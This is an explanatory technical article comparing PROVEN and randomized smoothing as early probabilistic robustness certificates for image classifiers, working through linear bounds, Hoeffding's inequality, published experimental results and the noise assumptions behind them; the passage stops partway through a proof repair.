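# PROVEN and Randomized Smoothing: Early Probabilistic Robustness Certificates and Their Noise Assumptions

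## What the two kinds of certificate promise

PROVEN and randomized smoothing were among the first methods to use probability to prove that an image classifier keeps its answer when its input changes slightly. PROVEN takes an unmodified neural network and bounds how often random noise of a known kind can change its answer. Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier from the network by deliberately adding noise. It then guarantees that the new classifier's answer stays the same under every change below a certain size, including changes chosen by an attacker.

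The idea of smoothing predates PROVEN. In February 2018, *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) described PixelDP, a network with a layer of random noise. In September, *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2018) proved a stronger guarantee for the same kind of classifier. The preprint of PROVEN (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) followed in December. In February 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave the technique its present name and a guarantee that no one can improve without knowing more about the underlying network. That paper and the final version of PROVEN (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2019) both appeared at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

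### Perturbations and how to measure them

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, one per pixel for a grey image and three per pixel for a colour one. It computes a score for each possible class and returns the class with the highest. An adversarial perturbation is a change to those numbers, often too small for a person to notice, chosen to make the classifier return a different class. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification of Machine Learning Models* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) reproduces the standard example, in which a network labels a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after a faint layer of noise is added. It also shows a stop sign with a few stickers on it, which any driver would still read correctly.

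A proof about "small" changes needs a way to measure size, and the literature mostly uses three measures. Suppose an image has three grey pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and an attacker brightens the first by 0.3, darkens the second by 0.4 and leaves the third unchanged. The perturbation is δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0).

- Its ℓ1 norm is the sum of the changes, ignoring signs: 0.3 + 0.4 + 0 = 0.7.
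- Its ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance: √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.
- Its ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change: 0.4.

A norm ball is the set of all inputs within a given distance of the original image, using one of these measures. The choice of measure affects which perturbations the ball contains. A perturbation of 0.4 on all three pixels lies inside the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.4, but its ℓ2 norm is 0.69, so it falls outside the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5. A change of 0.5 to only one pixel lies inside that ℓ2 ball but outside the ℓ∞ ball.

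The measures differ more as the number of pixels grows. Images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels. Shifting every pixel by 0.03 gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.03, an ℓ2 norm of 0.84 and an ℓ1 norm of about 23.5. Weng and colleagues report their results in ℓ∞ and Cohen and colleagues report theirs in ℓ2, so readers can't rank the two methods by comparing their radii directly. Cohen and colleagues note that a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 1.0 could change one pixel by the full 255 grey levels, or a thousand pixels by 8 levels each.

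### Worst-case certification

The older kind of proof, and the one from which PROVEN starts, is worst-case certification. It establishes that no input in a norm ball changes the prediction. For a classifier f, an image x and a radius r:

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r.

The margin function is the predicted class's score minus a rival class's score, so a worst-case certificate is equivalent to a proof that the margin against every rival stays positive throughout the ball.

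Such a proof gives more assurance than a record of failed attacks. As Cohen and colleagues observe, a failed attack shows only that this particular attack did not work, and stronger attacks later broke many defences that had looked sound.

Proving such a guarantee can take too much computation. Most of the networks in question use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which has two settings: it passes a positive number through unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Once every ReLU's setting is fixed, the whole network is a linear function, and a standard linear program can search the ball for an input on which the rival class scores higher. But a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of settings. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studied prototype collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft with 300 ReLUs each, which makes about 10⁹⁰ combinations. Its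 algorithm avoids most of that search by considering a ReLU's two settings separately only when necessary. It proved useful properties, for instance that the network always outputs "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

Clever methods of this kind are unlikely to remove the difficulty altogether. Katz and colleagues argued that the underlying decision problem (does some allowed input lead to a given kind of output?) is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large instance in a manageable time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The original proof had gaps. It relied on guessing an input and checking it, but did not show that the guessed numbers could be short enough to check quickly. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired the proof by guessing the switch settings instead and leaving the rest to a linear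 program. They also showed that the problem is already NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and one output. A robustness certificate is a "no" answer to this decision problem when the allowed inputs are the points in the ball and the output to rule out is a win for the rival class.

Researchers have kept working on exact methods, such as *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), a verification framework for convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. When Cohen and colleagues surveyed the field in 2019, however, they found no exact method that had gone beyond networks of about 100,000 activations, and those networks needed a style of training that limited what they could learn. Most certification is conservative. A conservative method either proves that the ball is safe or gives no answer, and it may give no answer even when the ball is safe. PROVEN builds on conservative methods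 that enclose the margin function between two linear functions of the input and check the lower one.

A worst-case certificate gives no information about images beyond its radius, partly because the true distance to the nearest misclassified image may be much larger than the proved one. Even an exact radius gives only the distance to that one image, and almost every other image beyond it could still be classified correctly. This is no comfort to someone worried about an attacker, but it can reasonably reassure someone worried about rounding of pixel values, preprocessing or background noise, the examples that Weng and colleagues give, because no one is steering the noise towards the misclassified image. PROVEN is useful for this reason. On one three-layer digit classifier, the worst-case method CROWN certified an average ℓ∞ radius of 0.024, and PROVEN raised it to 0.035 by allowing a 0.01%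 chance of misclassification.

### Three probabilities

The 0.01% is easy to misinterpret because three different probabilities appear in this literature and papers on both methods use the word "confidence".

PROVEN puts an upper limit on the violation probability, which is the chance that random noise in the input changes the prediction. The noise comes from outside the model, such as from a sensor or a compression step, and follows some distribution. When Weng and colleagues write of "99.99% confidence", they mean that this chance is at most 1 in 10,000. They compute the limit from a formula, without drawing samples, so "confidence" here does not refer to sampling error.

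Their paper also reports percentages that could be mistaken for violation probabilities. To show that random noise can be dangerous, they attacked small networks with it and reported success rates of up to 100% on 100 test images. These rates are the share of images on which the attack succeeded. The attack used as many as 300,000 noise samples, and an image presumably counted as a success once any sample had fooled the network, so the violation probability for a given image could still be tiny.

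The sampling error α is the chance that a bound estimated from random samples is wrong. Randomized smoothing has this error because nobody can calculate exactly how a large network responds to noise, so the response has to be estimated. Cohen and colleagues estimated it by running 100,000 noisy copies of each image through the network, with α set to 0.001. The failure probability comes only from this estimation, and Lecuyer and colleagues stress that their test is exact if one knows the true averages. Li and colleagues treated the error more roughly. They used 95% intervals and multiplied their reported accuracy by 95%.

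An α of 0.001 means that the certifying procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of issuing a false certificate for a given image, not that one perturbation in a thousand gets through. A false certificate could cover a perturbation that an attacker would find every time. Cohen and colleagues certified all 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and at this α one should expect at most ten false certificates among them. The person running the procedure can reduce α by drawing more samples or accepting a slightly smaller radius. A true violation probability is a property of the network and the noise, so more computation can't reduce it.

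In smoothing, the defender adds random noise to many copies of an image and runs the original network (the base classifier) on each. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the base classifier chooses most often. A class's vote share is the probability that the base classifier returns it under this noise. If the leading class has a vote share of 0.8, the base classifier gives some other answer on a fifth of the noisy copies, but the smoothed classifier still returns the leading class. A larger vote share for the leading class gives a larger certified radius, by a formula from the derivation of smoothing.

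The two kinds of certificate are related, which may explain some of the confusion. If the noise in the world had the same distribution as the noise the defender adds, and the leading class were also the base classifier's answer on the clean image, then one minus that class's vote share would be the base classifier's violation probability. Randomized smoothing uses this number to derive a different guarantee, which covers the smoothed classifier's response to any perturbation within a certain radius.

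### The two statements

With the probabilities separated, one can write down what each method asserts about an image.

PROVEN: this fixed network keeps its prediction on at least 99.99% of draws from a stated noise distribution.

Randomized smoothing: except with probability α, the smoothed classifier's prediction is constant for every perturbation within radius R.

In symbols, with f for the original network, g for the smoothed classifier, x for the image and X for a noisy version of it drawn from the distribution D:

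Pr over X ∼ D [ f(X) = f(x) ] ≥ 0.9999

Pr over the samples [ g(x + δ) = g(x) for every ‖δ‖ < R ] ≥ 1 − α

The words "for every" sit inside the brackets in the smoothing statement and have no counterpart in the PROVEN one. This is why smoothing is a defence against attackers and PROVEN, beyond the worst-case radius, is not: an attacker does not draw from D, and would go straight for the remaining 0.01%. (Strictly, the theorem of Weng and colleagues treats one rival class at a time. With ten digits there are nine rivals, and nine exceptions of 0.01% add up to at most 0.09%.)

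Weng and colleagues drew the distinction themselves, in a remark they added between the preprint and the conference version. They wrote that their goal was "to study the effect of random noises on standard neural networks input", whereas Lecuyer and Li and their colleagues were "adding a noise layer into the network and thus modifying the prediction rule". The modified rule of Lecuyer and colleagues picks the class with the highest average score under noise, and that of Li and colleagues picks the class predicted most often under noise.

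Later writers have not always distinguished the two kinds of certificate, partly because both are called probabilistic. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (2023) introduces smoothing as "a probabilistic certification framework", a phrase that describes PROVEN at least as well. The survey by Anderson and colleagues separates them more carefully. It lists PROVEN among works on random input uncertainty, discusses smoothing under malicious uncertainty, and describes smoothing as a probabilistic method with deterministic guarantees. The guarantees are deterministic only if the vote shares are known exactly. In practice the shares are estimated from samples, so a certificate can be wrong with probability up to α.

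Randomized smoothing does not bound the probability of a violation under natural input noise. Deriving such a bound requires an added assumption about how often the noise stays within the certified radius R, and ordinary noise may almost never do so. For example, a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for the ImageNet photo dataset, consists of 150,528 numbers. Independent grain with a standard deviation of 0.01, about two and a half grey levels out of 255, moves such an image by an ℓ2 distance of roughly 3.9. The largest radius in the headline ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues is 3.0, and at that radius they certified a correct answer on only 12% of the images they tried. The certificate therefore does not cover this grain, although the smoothed classifier would very probably handle it, since its base classifier was trained on far heavier noise.

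## How PROVEN turns linear bounds into a probability

PROVEN builds on an existing worst-case method that bounds the margin function above and below by linear functions of the pixels. It then calculates how often random noise can push the lower bound below zero. This calculation is manageable because the lower bound is a weighted sum of noisy pixels, and the behaviour of such sums is well studied.

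### Replacing each activation with straight lines

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) introduced the simplest of the worst-case methods, Fast-Lin, in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*. Suppose that, for every image in a norm ball, the input z to one ReLU stays between −1 and 3. The ReLU's graph bends at z = 0. The straight line that joins the two ends of the graph, 0.75z + 0.75, lies on or above it over the whole interval. Fast-Lin takes the parallel line 0.75z as the lower bound. For a range from l to u that includes zero, the two lines are

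u/(u − l) · z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l).

A ReLU is linear over the ball if its input stays positive there, and it always outputs zero if its input stays negative. Only ReLUs whose input range crosses zero introduce an error.

A network with two inputs is enough to show how the lines combine. Let the original input be (0.5, 0.5) and the ball be the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1, so each input can move by up to 1. The network has two ReLUs, with inputs z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, and its margin function is

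g(x) = 2·ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂) + 3.

Inside the ball, z₁ runs from −1 to 3 and z₂ from −2 to 2. To bound the margin from below, one puts in the lower line for z₁, which has a positive weight, and the upper line for z₂, which has a negative one:

g(x) ≥ 2·(0.75z₁) − (0.5z₂ + 1) + 3 = x₁ + 2x₂ + 2.

At the original input, this lower bound is 3.5, while the true margin is 5. The most harmful change lowers both inputs by 1, which reduces the bound by 1 + 2 = 3, to 0.5. The bound therefore stays positive throughout the ball, so the prediction is safe there. The bound is conservative, since the margin's true minimum in the ball is 2.

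For a real network the lower bound has the same form, A·x + d, where A holds one weight per pixel and d is a constant. If the bound equals μ at the original image, its minimum over an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε is μ − ε‖A‖₁, since the worst perturbation moves every pixel by the full ε in the harmful direction. In a multilayer network, Fast-Lin computes the range of every neuron in the first layer, uses those ranges to draw the lines, then uses the lines to compute the ranges in the second layer, continuing layer by layer to the margin. Slack in one layer's bounds carries into the ranges of later layers.

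In the Fast-Lin paper, Weng and colleagues report that the calculation takes about a second per image on one processor core for a three-layer network with 1,024 neurons per layer. On networks small enough for Reluplex to find the exact distance to the nearest misclassified image, Fast-Lin's average radius was between a third and a half of that distance. Some gap is hard to avoid. Weng and colleagues also prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always come within a factor of roughly ln n of the true ℓ1 distance, where n is the number of neurons.

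*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) described CROWN, which lets the lower line have a different slope from the upper one. CROWN gives the lower line a slope of 1 when u is at least as large as |l| and a slope of 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between that line and the ReLU. For a range from −1 to 3, the area falls from 1.5 to 0.5. A smaller area does not guarantee a better certificate. In the two-input network, CROWN's rule would lower the guaranteed margin from 0.5 to 0. But on the large networks that Zhang and colleagues tested, it raised the average certified radius by 19% to 26%. CROWN also covers smooth activation functions such as tanh and arctan, which it encloses between tangents and chords of the curve.

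*CNN-Cert* (Boopathy, Weng and colleagues, 2018) extended the approach to convolutional networks. It derived a pair of linear bounds for each common building block, including pooling layers and the residual blocks that add a layer's input back to its output. It then chained these bounds from the output back to the image. Fast-Lin and CROWN are special cases of this method. Because CNN-Cert worked with convolutions directly instead of rewriting them as fully connected layers, it ran up to 17 times faster than Fast-Lin.

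### The theorem

Now let random noise turn the original image into X, and suppose that X always stays inside the ball. The margin at X is at least A·X + d, so whenever A·X + d is positive the margin is positive too. The margin may also be positive on other occasions. Therefore

Pr[ A·X + d > 0 ] ≤ Pr[ g(X) > 0 ].

Weng and colleagues use this half of Theorem 3.1 for their certificates. The right-hand side is the probability that the predicted class keeps its lead over one rival, which we want to know but can't compute. The left-hand side involves only a weighted sum. One minus the left-hand side is therefore an upper limit on the violation probability for that rival. The theorem requires only that the linear function lie below the true margin everywhere in the ball, and does not treat the network as linear.

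The other half of the theorem uses the upper linear function to compute an upper bound on the probability that the prediction stays the same. A low bound would prove that the network is fragile under noise. However, the upper function is at least as large as the true margin, which is positive at the original image, so PROVEN's formula for bounded noise gives an upper bound of 1. With this formula, PROVEN can prove that a prediction is stable but not that it is unstable.

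### Computing the probability

The remaining task is to find the probability that A·X + d is zero or less. Its value at the original image is μ, so this happens when the noise lowers the weighted sum by at least μ.

If the noise on each pixel is independent, convolution gives the distribution of the sum. For two pixels, each possible total gets the combined probability of all the pairs of values that produce it. The remaining pixels are then added one at a time in the same way. The result is the exact distribution of the linear bound, apart from numerical error. Weng and colleagues recommend this method when the number of inputs is not large.

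For images they use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent, bounded random quantities can stray from its average. If the i-th quantity always lies in an interval of width wᵢ, the probability that the sum falls short of its average by t or more is at most exp(−2t²/Σwᵢ²). When the noise moves each pixel by at most ε in either direction, the i-th term of the weighted sum has width 2ε|Aᵢ|. Setting t = μ gives

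violation probability ≤ exp( −μ² / (2ε²‖A‖₂²) ), provided that μ is positive.

The corollary behind this formula requires noise that is independent from pixel to pixel, symmetric about the original value and never larger than ε. Weng and colleagues also give a formula for Gaussian noise, which has its own difficulties.

The two certificates use different norms of the same weights. The worst-case minimum contains ‖A‖₁, the sum of the weights' absolute values, because an attacker can push every pixel in the harmful direction at once. Hoeffding's formula contains ‖A‖₂ because independent random changes to the pixels mostly cancel, and ‖A‖₂ is usually much smaller than ‖A‖₁. For the formula to guarantee a violation probability of at most 0.01%, μ must be at least √(2 ln 10,000) ≈ 4.29 times ε‖A‖₂.

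### How large the gain can be

For an MNIST image with 784 pixels, suppose that μ = 1 and every weight in A is 0.05, so ‖A‖₁ = 39.2 and ‖A‖₂ = 1.4.

- The worst-case radius is 1/39.2 = 0.0255.
- The 99.99% radius is 1/(4.29 × 1.4) = 0.166, which is 6.5 times as large.

At a radius of 0.166, the linear bound falls to −5.5 for the worst image in the ball, so a worst-case proof fails by a wide margin. To produce that image, noise would have to move all 784 pixels by the full 0.166 in the same direction. If a separate fair coin toss decided whether each pixel moved up or down by 0.166, the probability of producing that image would be 1 in 2⁷⁸⁴.

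Hoeffding's inequality uses only the largest possible movement of each pixel. If the noise is spread evenly between −ε and ε, most pixels move by much less than ε, and the exact distribution of the sum would allow a radius of about 0.33 in this example, twice the radius from Hoeffding's inequality. The Hoeffding radius is smaller, but it holds for every noise distribution that meets the corollary's conditions.

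For fixed A and μ, the worst-case radius is μ/‖A‖₁ and the 99.99% radius is μ/(4.29‖A‖₂). The gain is therefore

‖A‖₁ / (4.29‖A‖₂).

With n inputs, the ratio ‖A‖₁/‖A‖₂ ranges from 1, when only one weight is nonzero, to √n, when all weights have the same size. Since √18 is about 4.24, which is less than 4.29, the Hoeffding bound at 99.99% can't be tighter than the worst-case bound with fewer than 19 inputs, whatever the weights are. With 19 inputs of equal weight, it is less than 2% tighter. At 99%, the minimum number of inputs falls to ten.

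The two-input network falls well below the threshold. At a radius of 1, its worst-case bound proves that the prediction cannot change, while Hoeffding's formula allows a violation probability of up to 29%. Both results are correct, but the worst-case one is stronger. The collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues verified have only five inputs, so they also fall below the threshold. The threshold comes from Hoeffding's inequality, not from Theorem 3.1. In the two-input example, convolution would show that A·X + d is always positive and give a violation probability of zero.

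Having many pixels doesn't guarantee a gain either. If the linear bound for a 784-input classifier puts nearly all its weight on ten inputs, the classifier gains no more than one with about ten inputs.

### Why the bound weakens as the ball grows

The gain formula holds A and μ fixed, but both depend on the radius. A larger ball widens the range of every neuron's input, and wider ranges move the lines further from the activation function. Zhang and colleagues point out that this dependence rules out a simple formula for the largest certifiable radius, so they search for it by bisection. PROVEN also uses bisection. It tries a radius ε, recomputes every range and line, and puts the new μ and A into Hoeffding's formula. If the violation probability meets the target, it tries a larger ε, and otherwise a smaller one. According to Weng and colleagues, PROVEN needs a few more of these searches than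 a worst-case method.

The two-input network shows how the bound weakens as the radius grows. At radii of 0.5, 1 and 2, Fast-Lin's lower bound at the original input is 4.5, 3.5 and 2.25, while the true margin there stays 5. The bound weakens because its lines must stay valid over a wider range. For example, the upper line for z₂ is 0.5z₂ + ε, which equals ε at z₂ = 0, where the ReLU outputs zero.

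This affects PROVEN more than it does a worst-case method, because PROVEN aims for radii where the lines are already looser. It also sets a limit, because once μ reaches zero, Hoeffding's formula gives no guarantee at any confidence level, even if the network would tolerate the noise almost every time.

### What the experiments found

Weng and colleagues tested PROVEN on networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with small images. For each image they computed the worst-case radius, using CROWN for fully connected networks and CNN-Cert for convolutional ones. They then searched for the largest ε at which Hoeffding's formula guaranteed an unchanged prediction with a probability of 99.99%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 5%. They averaged the results over 10 test images for fully connected networks and 100 for convolutional ones. The table gives some of these ℓ∞ radii,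 with pixel values scaled from −0.5 to 0.5. The label 3×[20] means three layers of 20 neurons each.

| Network | Worst-case radius | 99.99% radius | 5% radius | Gain at 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 3×[20], ReLU | 0.02236 | 0.03828 | 0.04009 | 1.7 |
| MNIST 2-layer convolutional, arctan | 0.03747 | 0.13114 | 0.23028 | 3.5 |
| MNIST residual network, ReLU | 0.01751 | 0.01827 | 0.01881 | 1.04 |
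| CIFAR-10 7×[1024], ReLU | 0.00189 | 0.00209 | 0.00210 | 1.1 |
| TinyImageNet 7-layer convolutional, ReLU | 0.07245 | 0.07367 | 0.0737 | 1.02 |

The figure of 3.5 in Weng and colleagues' abstract comes from the arctan network and is the best result for a normally trained network under bounded noise. The network's 99.99% radius is about 33 grey levels out of 255, a visible amount of grain. In their conference talk, Weng and colleagues claimed gains of up to 5.4 for normally trained networks and up to 7 for networks trained to resist attacks, but those came from the formula for Gaussian noise.

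Ten images is a small sample, so Weng and colleagues drew new samples 100 times to check how much the averages depended on the choice of images. On an MNIST 3×[1024] network, the average gain was about 45% with either 10 or 100 images, and its standard deviation across samples of ten was about one percentage point. The small samples are therefore a minor concern, at least for the networks they checked this way.

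With equal weights that didn't change with the radius, the formula would allow the radius to grow by a factor of 6.5 on MNIST's 784 inputs, 12.9 on CIFAR-10's 3,072 and about 26 on TinyImageNet's 12,288. The measured gains in the table instead shrink as the number of inputs increases, and on TinyImageNet the radius grew by less than 2%. Uneven weights may explain part of this, but the 5% column suggests that the main cause is the loosening of the linear bounds as the radius grows. A guarantee of 5% means that the prediction may change on 95% of draws. If A and μ stayed fixed, relaxing the target from 99.99% to 5% would multiply the radius by 13. It added only 5% on the MNIST 3×[20] network and almost nothing on TinyImageNet. In these cases the linear bounds loosen so sharply at a certain radius that accepting more risk hardly increases it.

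Weng and colleagues noticed that gains generally shrink as networks get deeper, and similarly suspected that the linear bounds become looser and the variance of the weighted sum grows. They also found that a tighter worst-case method increases PROVEN's radius more than it increases the worst-case radius. On the 3×[20] network, Fast-Lin and CROWN gave similar worst-case radii, 0.02127 and 0.02236. PROVEN reached 0.02694 starting from Fast-Lin and 0.03828 starting from CROWN. On a four-layer MNIST network with 1,024 neurons per layer, the gain was 2.1% with Fast-Lin and 33.9% with CROWN.

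Part of PROVEN's gain may come from making up for CROWN's loose bounds rather than from the difference between random noise and an attacker. In the Fast-Lin paper, Weng and colleagues had published exact distances for the 3×[20] network, computed with Reluplex. The nearest image misclassified as a randomly chosen rival class lay at an average ℓ∞ distance of 0.068. PROVEN's average 99.99% radius of 0.038 is well below that. The two averages come from different sets of images, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that for a typical image no perturbation of size 0.038, random or otherwise, would change the prediction to that rival. On this network, PROVEN seems to have recovered some of the radius that CROWN lost through loose bounds, though with a weaker guarantee. It is unknown whether the same is true on the larger networks, because exact methods could not handle them.

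The CIFAR-10 result is also small in absolute terms. A radius of 0.00209 is about half a grey level, less than the smallest change possible in an ordinary stored image. It is still relevant to rounding to the nearest grey level, which moves a pixel by up to 0.00196. That is slightly more than the average worst-case radius, 0.00189, and slightly less than PROVEN's average radius.

### From one rival to the whole prediction

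Theorem 3.1 covers one rival class at a time, so a guarantee for the prediction itself has to combine the guarantees for all the rivals. A worst-case method can take the smallest of the individual radii at no extra risk, as Zhang and colleagues do. With probabilistic guarantees, the risks add up, to at most 0.09% for the nine rivals on MNIST.

To restore the 99.99% guarantee, one can split the permitted 0.01% risk equally among the nine rival classes. This replaces the factor 4.29 with 4.78 and shrinks each radius by about 10% if the linear bounds stay the same. In the example with 784 equal weights, the radius would fall from 0.166 to 0.150. For TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the same correction would shrink the radius by about 20%. These reductions are modest because the radius depends on the permitted risk only through the square root of a logarithm. Adding the rivals' risks also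 overstates the total when a single draw of noise lets several rivals overtake the predicted class, because that draw is counted once for each rival.

### Inconsistencies in the paper

The conference paper is inconsistent about how much PROVEN lowers the confidence of a guarantee. In the text, Weng and colleagues give the decrease as η = 10⁻². Read as a fraction, that is 1%, which would make the guarantee 99%. But they label the column in their tables 99.99% and give the decrease in the captions as 0.01%. The preprint includes a definition that the conference version omits, in which the guarantee is (100 − η)%. This means η is a hundredth of a percentage point and the published radii are for 99.99%. In the 784-pixel example, a 99% target would raise the gain from 6.5 to 9.2.

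Both versions also describe the experimental noise as staying within the worst-case radius of the original image. Taken literally, this would make the experiment pointless, because the worst-case certificate already proves that such noise cannot change the prediction. The corollary instead uses the radius under test, and the published numbers make sense only if the experiments did too.

The tables may also contain a copying error. For the CIFAR-10 7×[1024] network, Weng and colleagues list the same worst-case radius, 0.00189, under both Fast-Lin and CROWN, but Zhang and colleagues had found CROWN's radius to be 26% larger than Fast-Lin's on a CIFAR-10 network of the same shape.

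### Attacks with random noise

Weng and colleagues attacked networks with random noise, drawing the change to each pixel either uniformly between −ε and ε or by coin toss. With ε = 0.25, coin-toss noise made a two-layer sigmoid network misclassify all 100 test images.

The success rate depends heavily on the number of draws, which could reach 300,000. If noise changes the prediction on 1 draw in 100,000, an attack with 300,000 draws succeeds 95% of the time. PROVEN's 99.99% certificate allows changes ten times as often, on 1 draw in 10,000. An attack can therefore have a high success rate on a network with a strong PROVEN certificate. In the published results for a two-layer tanh network trained to resist attacks, coin-toss noise with ε = 0.30 succeeded on 54% of images, while the average radius that PROVEN certified at 99.99% was 0.375.

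The rates are also hard to compare. On a three-layer arctan network, uniform noise succeeded on 7% of images at ε = 0.30, 24% at 0.25 and 55% at 0.20. Weaker noise should normally succeed less often, and Weng and colleagues do not explain the reversal. They state only the maximum number of draws, so the actual number may have differed between settings.

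## What PROVEN must assume about the noise

*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes PROVEN as a combination of linear relaxation and concentration inequalities, and the two parts need different assumptions. The linear relaxation gives linear bounds that are valid only while the noise stays inside the ball. The concentration inequality is Hoeffding's, which requires noise that is independent from pixel to pixel and has a known average. Weng and colleagues also assume that the noise is symmetric, although their result doesn't require it. They do not calculate what happens when an assumption fails, so the figures given here for such cases are this report's own illustrations.

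### Independence

Let S be the total change that the noise makes to the weighted sum, so that the linear bound reaches zero or less when S ≤ −μ. For any positive number s,

Pr[ S ≤ −μ ] ≤ exp(−sμ) × (the average of exp(−sS)).

If the noise is independent across pixels, the average on the right is a product of averages, one per pixel. Each is at most exp(s²ε²Aᵢ²/2), so the product is at most exp(s²ε²‖A‖₂²/2). Setting s = μ/(ε²‖A‖₂²) gives the formula that PROVEN uses. Without independence, the average does not split into a product, so the formula no longer follows.

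The error can be many orders of magnitude. For the classifier with 784 weights of 0.05 and μ = 1, Hoeffding's formula limits the violation probability at ε = 0.1 to 8 × 10⁻¹². Here we assume the network is itself linear, so the linear bound is exact. If a single coin toss moves every pixel by +0.1 or every pixel by −0.1, each pixel has the same distribution as it would with a coin of its own, but the weighted sum rises or falls by 3.92. A fall of 1 is enough to change the prediction, so the true violation probability is one half.

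The same thing can happen with any weights. If the coin determines whether all pixels move in their harmful directions or all move in their harmless ones, the weighted sum changes by ε‖A‖₁ either way. For a linear classifier, the violation probability then jumps from zero to one half as soon as ε reaches the worst-case radius. A 99.99% guarantee that allowed every kind of dependence between pixels could therefore never extend beyond that radius, so for bounded noise, PROVEN's entire gain over the worst-case radius comes from assuming independence.

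This contradicts the most natural reading of a remark Weng and colleagues added to the conference version, that the result extends to correlated noise "with the assumption that the sum of Wi is symmetric", where Wᵢ is the contribution of pixel i. In the brightness example, the sum is symmetric because it is +3.92 or −3.92 with equal probability, yet the formula is wrong by ten orders of magnitude. Symmetry of the sum guarantees only that a harmful change has a probability of at most one half.

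The remark is correct if it means applying Hoeffding's inequality to the whole sum as a single random variable. This replaces ‖A‖₂ with ‖A‖₁ in the formula. In the example, the limit becomes 97%, which is true but useless, and the 99.99% radius becomes 4.29 times smaller than the worst-case radius. Weng and colleagues may have recognised this weakness, since they list tighter bounds for correlated bounded noise as future work.

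Real noise usually falls between a separate coin flip for each pixel and one coin flip for the whole image. Suppose the 784 pixels form 49 square blocks of 16 pixels, with one coin flip per block. Each block then acts like a single pixel with a weight of 0.8, and the 99.99% radius falls from 0.166 to 0.042. That is still larger than the worst-case radius of 0.0255, but most of the gain is lost. In general, with equal weights, blocks of k pixels divide the gain by √k.

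Weak correlation matters too if it extends across the whole image. If every pair of pixels has a correlation of 0.01, the variance of the weighted sum is 8.8 times as large as with independent noise, and its standard deviation is about three times as large. The small correlations add up over more than 300,000 pairs.

For Gaussian noise, PROVEN can account exactly for correlations between pixels. A sum of jointly Gaussian pixels with weights A is Gaussian with variance AΣAᵀ, where the covariance matrix Σ lists how strongly each pair of pixels varies together. This requires knowing Σ, which has about 4.7 million distinct entries for a CIFAR-10 image. The paper's experiments hardly test this case. The 99.99% radii for correlated and uncorrelated Gaussian noise agree to within 0.3% for every network with results for both. The paper does not state how strong the correlations were. Either they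 were weak, or their effects largely cancelled between weights of opposite sign.

Weng and colleagues also suggest that their results may extend to some forms of negative correlation, where one pixel tends to fall when another rises. This works when the pixels' weights have the same sign, because the changes then offset each other, whereas weights with opposite signs make the changes reinforce each other. For example, if two pixels always change by equal and opposite amounts and have weights of 1 and −1, their contributions to the sum are identical.

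### Noise that leaves the ball

The linear bounds come from ranges that hold only inside the ball, so outside it the lower bound can lie above the true margin. For the two-input network at a radius of 1, the lower bound was x₁ + 2x₂ + 2. At (2.5, −2), well outside the ball, this bound equals 0.5 but the true margin is −0.5, so the prediction has changed even though the bound is positive.

A large enough ball contains all uniform or coin-toss noise, because that noise is bounded, but a ball of any size leaves out some Gaussian noise. Weng and colleagues therefore require the ball to contain 99.7% of the Gaussian noise, which they call the three-standard-deviation rule, and they write the resulting probability with "≈" instead of "≥". The formula for the weighted sum is exact for Gaussian noise, so the approximation presumably comes from the noise outside the ball.

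The 99.7% applies to one pixel. With independent pixels, the probability that all of them stay within three standard deviations is

- 0.9973⁷⁸⁴ ≈ 12% for MNIST
- 0.9973³⁰⁷² ≈ 0.025% for CIFAR-10.

So a typical noisy digit lies outside the ball, as does almost every noisy CIFAR-10 image. Even a single pixel would break a 99.99% certificate, which can fail on at most 0.01% of draws, because the pixel leaves the ball on 0.27% of them.

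Weng and colleagues describe noise with a standard deviation σ of at most a third of the worst-case radius, but the published radii fit a σ of a third of the radius under test, ε. On the two-layer arctan network, Hoeffding's formula gave average radii of 0.189 for a 75% guarantee and 0.203 for a 50% guarantee. These guarantees need μ to be at least 1.67 and 1.18 times ε‖A‖₂, respectively. A 99.99% Gaussian guarantee with σ = ε/3 needs a factor of 1.24. Interpolating between the two Hoeffding radii gives 0.2010 for that factor, close to the published Gaussian radius of 0.20094.

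This helps explain why the Gaussian gain on that network was 5.4, compared with 3.5 for bounded noise. Gaussian noise with σ = ε/3 is milder than the harshest noise that Hoeffding's formula has to cover. With this σ, only 12% of the noisy images fall inside the ball. The published 99.99% is a good estimate of how often the linear function stays positive, but it isn't a proved lower limit on how often the prediction stays the same.

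The proof needs only a small repair. If the linear bound is positive and the noise is inside the ball, the margin must be positive. Therefore

Pr[ g(X) > 0 ] ≥ Pr[ A·X + d > 0 ] − Pr[ X leaves the ball ].

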